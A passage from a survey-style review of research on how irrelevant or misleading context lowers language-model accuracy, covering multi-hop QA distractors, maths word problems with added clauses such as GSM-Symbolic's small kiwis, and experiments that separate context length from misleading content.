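In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) later tried to build questions without these shortcuts. They began with a simple calculation. If a model gets each of a question's *k* steps right with probability *p*, it completes the whole chain with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If it can do the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*, skipping them gives it a better chance of answering correctly whenever *r* > *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* = 0.9 and four steps, the chain succeeds only 66% of the time, so longer questions can make a shortcut more attractive.

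To keep *r* low, they built the questions from single steps:

1. They took simple questions from five existing datasets and joined two if the answer to the first was a name in the second. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" became "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
2. They trained models to answer the first question without its passage, and the second with the linking name hidden. They dropped pairs for which these models did too well. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.
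3. They linked the remaining pairs into chains of two to four steps, and crowdworkers wrote each chain as a natural question.
4. They gave each question 20 passages, and took the distractors from the gold passages of other questions.
5. They made an unanswerable twin of each question by removing the answer to one of its steps from the passages.

The table compares the result with HotpotQA, using training sets of equal size. All scores are F1. The third row is for a model that had to pick out the gold passages without seeing the question.

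| Test | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from a single passage | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Answering without connecting the passages (DiRe) | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Finding the gold passages without the question | 67.6 | 0.0 |
| People, with all the passages | 84.5 | 78.0 |

The zero in the third row comes from the choice of distractors. When Trivedi and colleagues took distractors from all of Wikipedia, the model again found the gold passages without the question, scoring 66.4. Passages that people had chosen to write questions about evidently looked different from ordinary ones. The unanswerable twins made shortcuts even less useful. The single-passage model's score fell to 2.3 when it had to recognise which twin had an answer as well as give that answer.

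However, the filters could remove only shortcuts that 2021 models could find. They also left in most of the facts that a current model can recall from training, so a model that can name Namibia's first president without the documents can skip that step.

### Two false passages that lead to another answer

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) found that the false passages Jiang and Bansal wrote no longer lowered scores when tested on three open large language models. Mixtral scored 58.0 F1 with and without them, and two Llama 2 models did slightly better with them. Because each of these passages imitates only the last step of a question, Bhuiya and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that imitate the whole chain of evidence.

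One of their questions asks who created the 2003 remake of an overhead-view vehicular combat game that the company Bally Midway developed in 1983. The gold passages identify the game as *Spy Hunter* and the creator of the remake as Adam Dawes. The false chain is made as follows:

1. **Split the question.** The first part asks which game Bally Midway developed, and the second asks who remade it.
2. **Change one detail.** A program finds a word or name that can change without making the question nonsensical. Here, the developer becomes Atari.
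3. **Write the passages.** GPT-4 invents an answer to each altered part and writes a short article around it. The first article describes *Road Blaster*, a vehicular combat game that Atari developed in 1983. The second names Jonathan Fields as the creator of its 2003 remake.
4. **Replace two distractors.** The false articles take the place of two of the original eight, so there are still ten passages.

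The question does not change, so the right answer is still Adam Dawes, but GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields". To reject Fields, a model only has to notice that the question asks for a game by Bally Midway.

The table shows F1 on the original items and on the same items with the false passages added. Longformer is an older type of model that the researchers trained on HotpotQA.

| Model | Two false passages | Four false passages | Relative loss with four |
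|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.1 to 79.9 | 91.1 to 77.0 | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 to 56.0 | 78.5 to 43.1 | 45% |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 to 53.9 | 72.7 to 51.3 | 29% |
| Mixtral | 67.9 to 50.1 | 68.7 to 43.4 | 37% |
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 to 36.5 | 40.9 to 26.1 | 36% |
| Longformer | 81.0 to 66.1 | 85.1 to 50.7 | 40% |

GPT-4 was clearly the most robust, although it was tested on only 250 questions and with a different mix of false passages. The large language models in the table first came out in 2022 and 2023, so these losses are those of an earlier generation.

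Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models tend to ignore misleading words but follow misleading chains of reasoning. Their comparisons only partly support the claim about chains. In some items, the false passages were unlinked: they came from different chains, so one did not lead to the next. Linking made a large difference for Llama-2-13B, which lost 15 points with linked passages and 7 with unlinked ones. But Llama-2-70B lost 16 and 13 points, and GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with unlinked passages. For most of the models, a well-written passage close to one step of the question caused much of the drop by itself.

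Poor writing may also explain why the older passages failed. Jiang and Bansal's program swapped words mechanically, and one of its passages describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an Indian technology company. A language model may ignore such a passage because it is odd, without checking it against the question.

The models also had trouble combining facts when there were no false chains. In 25% of cases, Llama-2-13B answered both parts of a question correctly when the researchers asked them separately, but got the full question wrong.

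### Whether people would fall for it

Ho and colleagues define an adversarial example as one designed to mislead models but not people. If people also choose Jonathan Fields, the item itself may be flawed. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore checked for false passages that contradicted the gold ones. They read all 132 items in which the program had changed an ordinary word, and discarded 13. They also checked 100 of the 547 items with a changed name and found no contradictions.

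They also gave 49 questions to five people, who chose the right option 70.6% of the time on average. This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that people had no difficulty finding the right answer. Combining the five participants' answers raised the score to 84.6%, and at least one of them was right on 95.9% of the questions. The test was easier than the models' version because people saw only the relevant sentences and had four or five options. But if a participant reported a contradiction, their answer counted as wrong even when it matched the key.

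No group answered the same questions without the false passages, so the study can't show whether those passages lowered people's scores. It does suggest most of the items have a defensible right answer, though participants described some items as "a bit tricky".

### Successors and newer models

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) extended the method to longer questions and newer models. They started from MuSiQue and replaced every fact in the chain with an invented one, so that a model could not answer from memory. They used a language model to rewrite the gold passages to match. For a question with *N* steps, they added *N* false chains, each departing from the true one at a different step. A chain that departs at the last step is especially demanding, because a model can follow all the earlier steps correctly and still choose the wrong answer.

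Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.0 F1 with the original gold passages, 62.0 with the rewritten ones and 57.3 with the false chains added. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.4, 31.2 and 25.2 in the same three conditions. Without any passages, neither model gave any exact answers, so neither could answer the questions from memory.

For both models, rewriting the facts lowered scores at least twice as much as adding the false chains. Yun and colleagues attribute the drop from rewriting to the models' difficulty in setting aside remembered facts. But the rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, and they report no human check of the items.

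Gemini 2.5 Pro also has two reported scores on the full test, 57.3 and 53.9. The separate scores for questions with two, three and four steps average to 53.9. If 53.9 is correct, the false chains lowered the score by about 8 points instead of 5. Either way, a strong model from 2025 still had this weakness, but it lost much less than GPT-3.5 did.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.7 on the original gold passages and 49.0 on the full test, but Yun and colleagues did not separately measure the two losses behind this drop. The model's score fell from 52.8 on two-step questions to 36.1 on four-step ones. The longer questions also have more false chains, so this decline could come from the extra steps or the extra false chains.

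A larger model is not necessarily more robust to distractors. *Bactrainus* (2025) reports that on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17 F1 points lower with all the passages than with only the relevant sentences. Llama 3.1 70B lost 21 points, and with all the passages it scored only slightly higher than the 8B model, at 58.6 against 57.2. Giving the models the full gold passages instead of selected sentences lowered F1 by at most about 2 points, so most of the loss came from adding the other passages. These were ordinary distractors, and the added length may account for part of the loss.

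*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) shows the effect of a second chain in its simplest form. The researchers gave LLaMA2-7B statements that an invented species belongs to a genus and that this genus belongs to a family. When they added a second chain about another species, the probability that the model named the right family fell by half, as one would expect if it were guessing between the two families. Both chains were equally true, and the model only had to follow the one that began with the species in the question.

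The strongest models in these experiments are from 2025, so the results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 resist false chains. A later section covers Lee and colleagues' tests of reasoning models with several kinds of noise.

### Passages that do not fit and passages that disagree

A false passage may require a model to notice that the passage doesn't fit the question, or to decide which of two conflicting sources to believe. The following invented passages about the flood at Marn show the difference. The gold passage is a weather report that gives three days of rain as the cause.

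| Added passage | Problem | What a careful reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| A failed dam gate flooded Osk in March. | It concerns another flood. | Answer "rain" |
| A failed dam gate flooded Marn, a town in another country. | Two towns share a name. | Work out which town the question means |
| On Tuesday night, before engineers inspected the dam, officials blamed a failed gate for the flood at Marn. | A later report may have replaced it. | Compare the dates |
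| A failed dam gate, not rain, flooded Marn on Tuesday. | The sources conflict. | Look for a reason to trust one, or report both |

Only the last passage creates a conflict that close reading cannot resolve. *ConflictScore* (2026) defines a claim as having conflicting evidence if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. By this definition, the Osk passage does not conflict with the weather report. Blaming the dam is therefore clear evidence of careless reading with the Osk passage, but not with the last one.

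Other classifications use "conflict" more broadly. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes names shared by several people or things, misinformation, and conflicts that require reasoning about time. Careful reading can often resolve conflicts over names and dates, but misinformation requires judging the source.

The *Spy Hunter* item tests only the first demand, because an Atari game can have its own remake. Another item by Bhuiya and colleagues is less clear. It asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. In the gold passages, the arena is the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. In the false ones, the team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500. Playoff games can also be home games, so a reader could think the passages contradict each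 other. The better answer is still 3,677, since only the gold passages mention home games explicitly, but choosing 4,500 is weaker evidence of careless reading.

Tests with unreliable sources mostly concern the second demand. According to *The Facade of Truth* (2026), fabricated evidence makes models more likely to believe misinformation, and in one example it also changed GPT-5's recommendations. This is a serious weakness in a system that people ask for advice. But a person who couldn't check the evidence might also change their mind, so the result doesn't show that the model read carelessly.

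In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were much better at resolving contradictions between sources than at ignoring a dubious source. The researchers infer that the models recognise differences in quality but still tend to copy whatever is in the context. Reasoning models did better, but sometimes copied bad information even after warning against it in their reasoning traces. When sources contradicted each other, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes answered "I don't know", which would be sensible if nothing showed which source was better.

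The instructions in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) rank official bodies, peer-reviewed journals and major news organisations above blogs and social media, which gives models grounds for preferring one source over another. Under these instructions, models should use the label "misinformation" only when the retrieved documents themselves give a clear basis for it.

Real searches can produce both problems at once. *SealQA* (2025) uses naturally occurring questions and includes ambiguity, misinformation, facts that have changed and irrelevant search results. This is closer to what people encounter online than an invented chain about *Road Blaster*, but an overall score can't show which of these a model failed to handle.

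An experimenter could tell the two errors apart by writing a second version of each false passage. In the first version, Jonathan Fields remade *Road Blaster*, and in the second he remade *Spy Hunter*, the game in the question. A model that names Fields only in the second case distinguishes between the games but relies on the wrong source. A model that names him in both cases probably fails to distinguish between the games.

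## Irrelevant facts in mathematics problems

Arithmetic leaves less room to argue about the right answer than some of the distractors in the previous section did. An experimenter can add a sentence about someone's shoe size to a school problem and keep the same answer key, because the sentence should not change the answer. Most of these experiments start from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps and use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

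### One added sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 of these problems and used templates to add one irrelevant sentence at a time. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone connected to a character, and whether its number was similar in size to those in the problem. For example, in a problem about how many more tickets Jeanne needs for fairground rides, one added sentence is about her neighbor riding 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. The full benchmark, GSM-IC, has 58,052 problems.

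OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems when it wrote out its steps, and 72.4% of a sample with irrelevant sentences added. Its accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on topic (63.1%) than when it was off topic (80.7%), while the size of the number in the sentence made little difference. The model solved every sampled version of only 6 of the 100 original problems.

The model sometimes made errors without using the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the problem included a sentence about a neighbor who buys shampoo every ten months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. It ignored the ten months but did not account for each bar lasting two months.

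The model could usually still find the right answer. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of problems, and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. Without voting, telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%.

The choice of problems may exaggerate the loss. The researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. With the same prompt, the model solved only about 60% of a wider sample, so it may have solved some of the 100 selected problems by luck. In that case, even a harmless rewording would have lowered its score.

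### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a second set, called NoOp because the added statement requires no operation, they inserted a clause that seems relevant but has no effect on the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the answer is

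44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Accuracy without the clause | Accuracy with the clause | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
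| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns rather than reason formally, imitating solution steps from their training data. On this account, the training problems contain only facts needed for the solution, so models learn to turn every statement into an operation. For example, they subtract when a problem mentions that some of the fruit is smaller, and multiply whenever it mentions a discount.

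In a further test, each prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, followed by the version with it. Several models did no better. But some others, which were weaker on ordinary problems, improved a great deal, so examples can sometimes reduce the weakness.

They also argued from the first set of problems, where scores fell when only names and numbers changed, but this evidence is weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which accounted for four of those changes. They did not analyze the NoOp problems, where most of the losses are far too large to be due to chance.

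### Why mention the small ones?

A more serious objection is that the added facts may be relevant. Word problems rarely include facts that the solver doesn't need, so a reader told that five kiwis were small might reasonably wonder whether Oliver threw them away. A model that subtracts them may likewise be guessing at what the writer meant.

The strength of this excuse depends on the problem's wording. One NoOp problem asks how much more ten $9 loaves cost than ten $3 muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, since donating the items does not change their price. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. That is hard to call a failure of reasoning, because the "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question. Another problem lists the prices of some school supplies and asks what Liam should pay now,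 given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the $291 total, which is much harder to defend because the question asks what he should pay "now".

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the NoOp problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports an attempt to rebuild them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of them as truly irrelevant. One discarded clause states that a review changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which could change his total.

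The experiment tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. With the unsorted clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. With the 117 approved clauses, it fell by 0 to 2 points, indistinguishable from no change. GPT-4o was the same version that lost 32 points in the original study, so better models cannot explain the difference.

However, the sorting may also have removed clauses that were not ambiguous. In another discarded clause, an item was on sale for €12 last month, which a careful reader would ignore when asked for today's price. A language model that sorts distractors may label as "ambiguous" exactly those that confuse language models, leaving only the easy ones. Claude Opus, used as a second judge, approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only weakly. But the loss in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero with either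 selection.

Qu and Gomes, whose work on the internals of Llama-3.3-70B appeared in the first section, also rebuilt the NoOp problems, but they selected clauses that were plausible enough to distract. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and a person chose one that met this criterion and left the answer unchanged. Qu and Gomes compared these clauses with neutral ones of the same length, with and without the number.

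| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral, no number | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Neutral, same number as the NoOp clause | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| NoOp | 78.0% | 55.6% |

The extra length hardly lowered scores. Adding a number to a neutral clause lowered Llama's score by about 4 points and Gemma's by about 7. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for this drop, because the researchers wrote these clauses to have no bearing on the calculation. The NoOp wording lowered Llama's score by another 12 points and Gemma's by another 23, and some of that drop may come from interpretations that a person would also find reasonable.

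Qu and Gomes also tested the role of the components involved in the NoOp errors in ordinary problems. Switching these components off reduced Llama's accuracy on problems it had previously solved to 2%, while switching off the same number of random components elsewhere left it at 98%. Llama therefore depends on these components to plan ordinary solutions too. The repair described in the first section, which fixed about half of the failed problems, is less specific than it looked, because amplifying random components fixed 19%.

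### Problems built from graphs

A problem's structure can also rule out ambiguity. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a benchmark in which a program builds each problem from a graph. Each node is a quantity, and arrows run from each quantity to the ones that depend on it.

1. The program generates a graph without loops and picks out a solution path with a chosen number of steps.
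2. It adds a chosen number of distractor nodes off the path. These may depend on quantities in the solution, but the solution never depends on them.
3. It turns every connection into a sentence using the same set of templates, and shuffles the sentences.

In one example, the task is to find how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, which makes 4. The Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets, which makes 16. The benchmark records the answer as 1 because it keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid large numbers. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities in the solution.

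A solver who assumes that every fact matters still cannot fit the Seafood Supermarkets into the answer. The style of the sentences does not show which facts are relevant either, so the solver has to trace which quantities depend on which.

The program can also check each step. Step accuracy is the share of solutions in which every equation is correct and uses only quantities already defined. Path accuracy is the share with the right dependencies and no extraneous quantities, regardless of arithmetic errors. Answer accuracy depends only on the final number.

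Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, increasing the distractors from one to fifteen lowered step accuracy from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Distractors also did more harm in longer problems. The researchers describe the error rate *E* as roughly following a power law in the number of distractors *m*:

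*E* ∝ *m*<sup>δ</sup>

Grok's estimated exponent δ is 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones, so doubling the distractors would multiply its errors by about 1.08 and 1.40, respectively. The five-step exponent can't describe step accuracy over the whole range of distractor counts, because Grok already failed 57% of five-step problems with one distractor, and at that rate its errors would pass 100% with four. The formula is best read as a sign that distractors do more harm when a problem needs more steps.

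The low scores also reflect strict marking, since one bad equation fails the whole solution even if the final answer is right. Answer accuracy fell too but stayed relatively high, perhaps partly because only five answers are possible. Since every distractor lengthens the problem, the experiment does not separate the effect of distraction from that of length.

### Training on distracting problems

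Yang and colleagues then trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems of up to 15 steps. The table shows its step accuracy after training with different amounts of distraction.

| Distractors in training | Test with distractors, up to 15 steps | Test with distractors, 16 to 22 steps | Test without distractors, up to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% |
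| Few | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% |
| Moderate number | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% |
| Many | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems and did not lower it on clean ones. Training with only a few distractors helped on problems of familiar length but made the model worse on clean problems and on longer problems. Even training with many distractors helped little on problems of more than 15 steps, so the model had not learned a method that works at any length.

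Distractors affected the arithmetic as well as the choice of path. After training on clean problems only, the model's step accuracy on problems with distractors was about 5 points below its path accuracy, so it sometimes found the right dependencies and then miscalculated. After training with distractors, the gap was 1.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model to score partial solutions and used the scores to choose which to continue. This raised the best model's accuracy on the longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%. All the training and test problems used the same templates, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary prose.

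### Distractors that fit the story

GSM-DC's supermarket problems allow clean experiments but read strangely, and GSM-IC has a related problem. *DIMSUM* (2025), a method that gives models an outline of how the statements in a problem relate, does not use GSM-IC because additions such as a brother's shoe size make the text awkward or incoherent. A model could learn to skip such sentences because they are odd.

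In *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to generate distractors that fit the story. GPT-3.5 Turbo adds a condition to a GSM8K problem, then checks in four rounds whether the condition introduces a new quantity, makes the problem harder, fits the existing story, and is free of faults such as changing the solution or stating that it is irrelevant. If a check fails, the model receives the explanation and makes another attempt. In one finished problem, the question is how many slices Albert eats if he finishes two large and two small pizzas, and the added condition gives the number of slices in a medium one.

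Llama 2 7B solved 62.0% of the original problems and 40.2% of the new ones. Two earlier sets of altered problems had lowered its score by only about 6 points, and the researchers took the larger drop as a sign of better distractors. But faulty problems would also lower the score, and the same model both wrote and checked the added conditions. In one printed example, its explanation for rejecting a condition about a 10% service fee on lottery tickets refers to a three-digit serial number that appears nowhere in the problem. The researchers report no human check of the whole set and tested only one model, from 2023.

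### How people do

Irrelevant facts also mislead people. Shi and colleagues cite studies from 1979, 1999 and 2002 in which such facts significantly reduced accuracy in some children and even in adults. The 1979 study examined differences between younger and older adults, and the 1999 study linked intrusions of irrelevant information to working memory in poor problem solvers. A fall in accuracy therefore does not prove that a solver is only matching patterns, unless it proves the same of these people.

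It is not known whether irrelevant facts mislead people as much as they mislead models, because none of the experiments on GSM-IC, NoOp or GSM-DC gave people the same problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change, but they did not test any pupils. The nearest direct comparison is in language comprehension, where *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference beyond the literal text. A clause about small kiwis invites that kind of inference.

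People also expect a school problem to have an answer they can calculate. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved all 213 standard problems in each of five runs, but also produced solutions to 29% of problems that made no sense, where it should have objected.

### Whether the 2024 conclusion still holds

Models from 2025 still lost accuracy on some of these tests. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a benchmark of school problems in Bangla, adding two distractors lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. The test had only 60 problems. The added facts were related to the story, so ambiguity may again have contributed.

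Newer models are steadier on average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text changed the average scores of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b by between −2.1 and +0.4 points. GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off lost the most. Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change, as happened in Jiang and Zhai's puzzles about people in a line. Long additions to hard problems still do more damage. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's score on olympiad problems fell from 73.8% to 64.0%.

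This evidence contradicts the claim that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. Clearly irrelevant clauses barely reduced the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 or of GPT-4o, one of the models on which the claim was based. Results for the open models that Qu and Gomes tested do support the narrower finding that a suggestive clause can make a model fail a problem it otherwise solves.

The remaining dispute is over how to count the clauses that GPT-5.5 discarded, since these produced most of the drop. An experimenter could test this by giving those problems to people. The models' answers would be errors if nearly everyone ignored the added fact, but the problems would be at fault if many people also subtracted the small kiwis.

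## Experiments that separate length from misleading content

Adding distractors to a test item, such as three extra documents about floods, gives a model more wrong causes to choose from but also makes the context several times longer. Many of the losses in earlier sections could come from either change. In the pilot for the shared task on news events, for instance, the summaries removed irrelevant material and also shortened the text.

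To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs three versions of each item: one with no added text, one with random text of length *L*, and one with hard negatives of the same length. If *A* is the model's accuracy on each version, then

length effect = *A*(no added text) − *A*(random text of length *L*)

content effect = *A*(random text of length *L*) − *A*(hard negatives of length *L*)

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly from the gold passages alone, 84% when thirty pages on unrelated subjects are added, and 70% when the thirty added pages are hard negatives instead. Length then accounts for 6 points of the 20-point loss, and misleading content for the other 14.

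These numbers depend on what the experimenter uses as filler. Models perform differently with thirty pages of blank space, one sentence repeated thousands of times, essays or encyclopedia passages.

### Length when the evidence is easy to find

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer input hurts a model's performance even when the model can find the evidence. They split each problem into evidence and a question, kept the evidence in one piece at the start, and inserted filler between the two. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval (a set of short programming tasks). A fourth task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

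In a separate run, the models had to repeat the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, repeated 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, as many as it did without the essays. Yet its accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, or from 0.51 to 0.19 after the correction for guessing.

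The content of essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried blank space and masked tokens, which take up positions in the context but are invisible to the model. The table shows how many points Llama lost with 30,000 tokens of each filler. Each loss is relative to the score without filler in the same experiment, and those scores differed by about two points at most.

| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Blank space | Blank space before the evidence | Masked tokens |
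|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 96.0% | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| MMLU | 63.2% | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |

Essays hurt performance more than blank space did on every task, so their content probably mattered even though it was unrelated to the problems. Putting the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence was next to the question, reduced the drop in performance on the variable sums and HumanEval but hardly changed it on the other two tasks. The distance between evidence and question therefore explains only part of the drop.

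In one printed example of such a failure, the problem gives *x*<sub>1</sub> = 100, *x*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> + 46. With 25,000 spaces in the context, the model correctly wrote that *x*<sub>2</sub> is also 100, but three steps later it answered that it could not find *x*<sub>3</sub> because it did not have the value of *x*<sub>2</sub>.

The recitation test proves less than the paper's title suggests, because a model that can copy the evidence when told to may still fail to use it when solving the problem. That possibility also makes Du and colleagues' proposed remedy plausible. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt that contains the recitation but not the long text.

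Having the model recite the relevant text before answering raised the GSM8K accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7% when the prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays. The method also added 5.6 points without the essays, so part of the gain doesn't come from undoing the effect of length. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two sets of multi-document questions. The method depends on accurate recitation, because a model that copies out a hard negative will then answer from it.

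### Uneven results from commercial models

Du and colleagues tested three commercial models with blank space only. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score did not fall on the variable sums, but it fell 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 points on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0's GSM8K score rose 8.6 points at 15,000 tokens and 6.2 points at 30,000.

Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. (The version is 3.5 in the results table but 3.7 in the text.) Guessing would give 25%, so losing the ability to solve the problems can't be the whole explanation. The prompt asked for only the number of the right option, and Claude may have answered in some other form. Its scores on the variable sums also match its HumanEval scores at every length, which suggests a copying error in at least one row. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so these results are weak evidence about any single commercial model, but they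 don't show the general collapse seen in the small open models.

### Blank space is not neutral

Masking keeps the visible text exactly the same as in the short version, but the hidden tokens still count towards the position numbers that a model uses to keep words in order. This makes masking a less pure test of length than it appears, because the evidence and the question end up tens of thousands of positions apart with nothing in between, which doesn't happen in training.

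Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether this gap causes the damage. The task was to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context. With 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, answered at least 96% of questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 50% when Liu masked the same filler, so the loss from masking is a poor measure of the effect of length.

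Blank space has a similar problem. With 4,096 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows on MMLU:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

The model may handle thousands of consecutive spaces badly because they are rare in ordinary writing rather than because they make the input longer.

These results weaken the evidence from two of the three experiments by Du and colleagues. They do not explain the experiment with essays, where ordinary prose lowered Llama's MMLU score by 21.4 points at only 7,500 tokens.

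Ordinary prose can also lower the accuracy of much newer models. *Reasoning Shift* put a long passage of Shakespeare before each problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6%. The models showed no sign of confusing the passage with the problem, and at most briefly noted that it was irrelevant.

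However, the models reasoned less. The average reasoning trace of gpt-oss-120b shrank from 10,762 tokens to 3,711. To find out why, the researchers took traces that Qwen3-32B had almost finished and let the model continue them in different contexts. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often.

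The added text seems to make checking less effective as well as less frequent. When the researchers made Gemma 4 31B recheck its solutions to olympiad problems, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the context, and to 71.8% with it removed. The model scored 72.7% when the text was never added.

Lee and colleagues found that hard negatives, distractors more similar to the question, made reasoning traces longer and accuracy lower, while longer distractors did not lengthen the traces. This is some evidence that the effects of length and content arise in different ways.

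### Hard negatives against random documents of the same length

In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of both length and misleading content using real documents. Their 270 human-written questions cover 85 long documents, such as research papers, product manuals and financial reports. Each question appears in five versions: with its source document alone, with two or four hard negatives added, and with two or four random documents added.

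The random documents were hard negatives for other questions, so both groups came from the same searches and passed the same checks. They were also similar in length, at 10 to 40 pages each. The main intended difference was whether the topic matched the question. The table gives the two effects in percentage points, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Documents added | Length effect | Content effect |
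|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | −0.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

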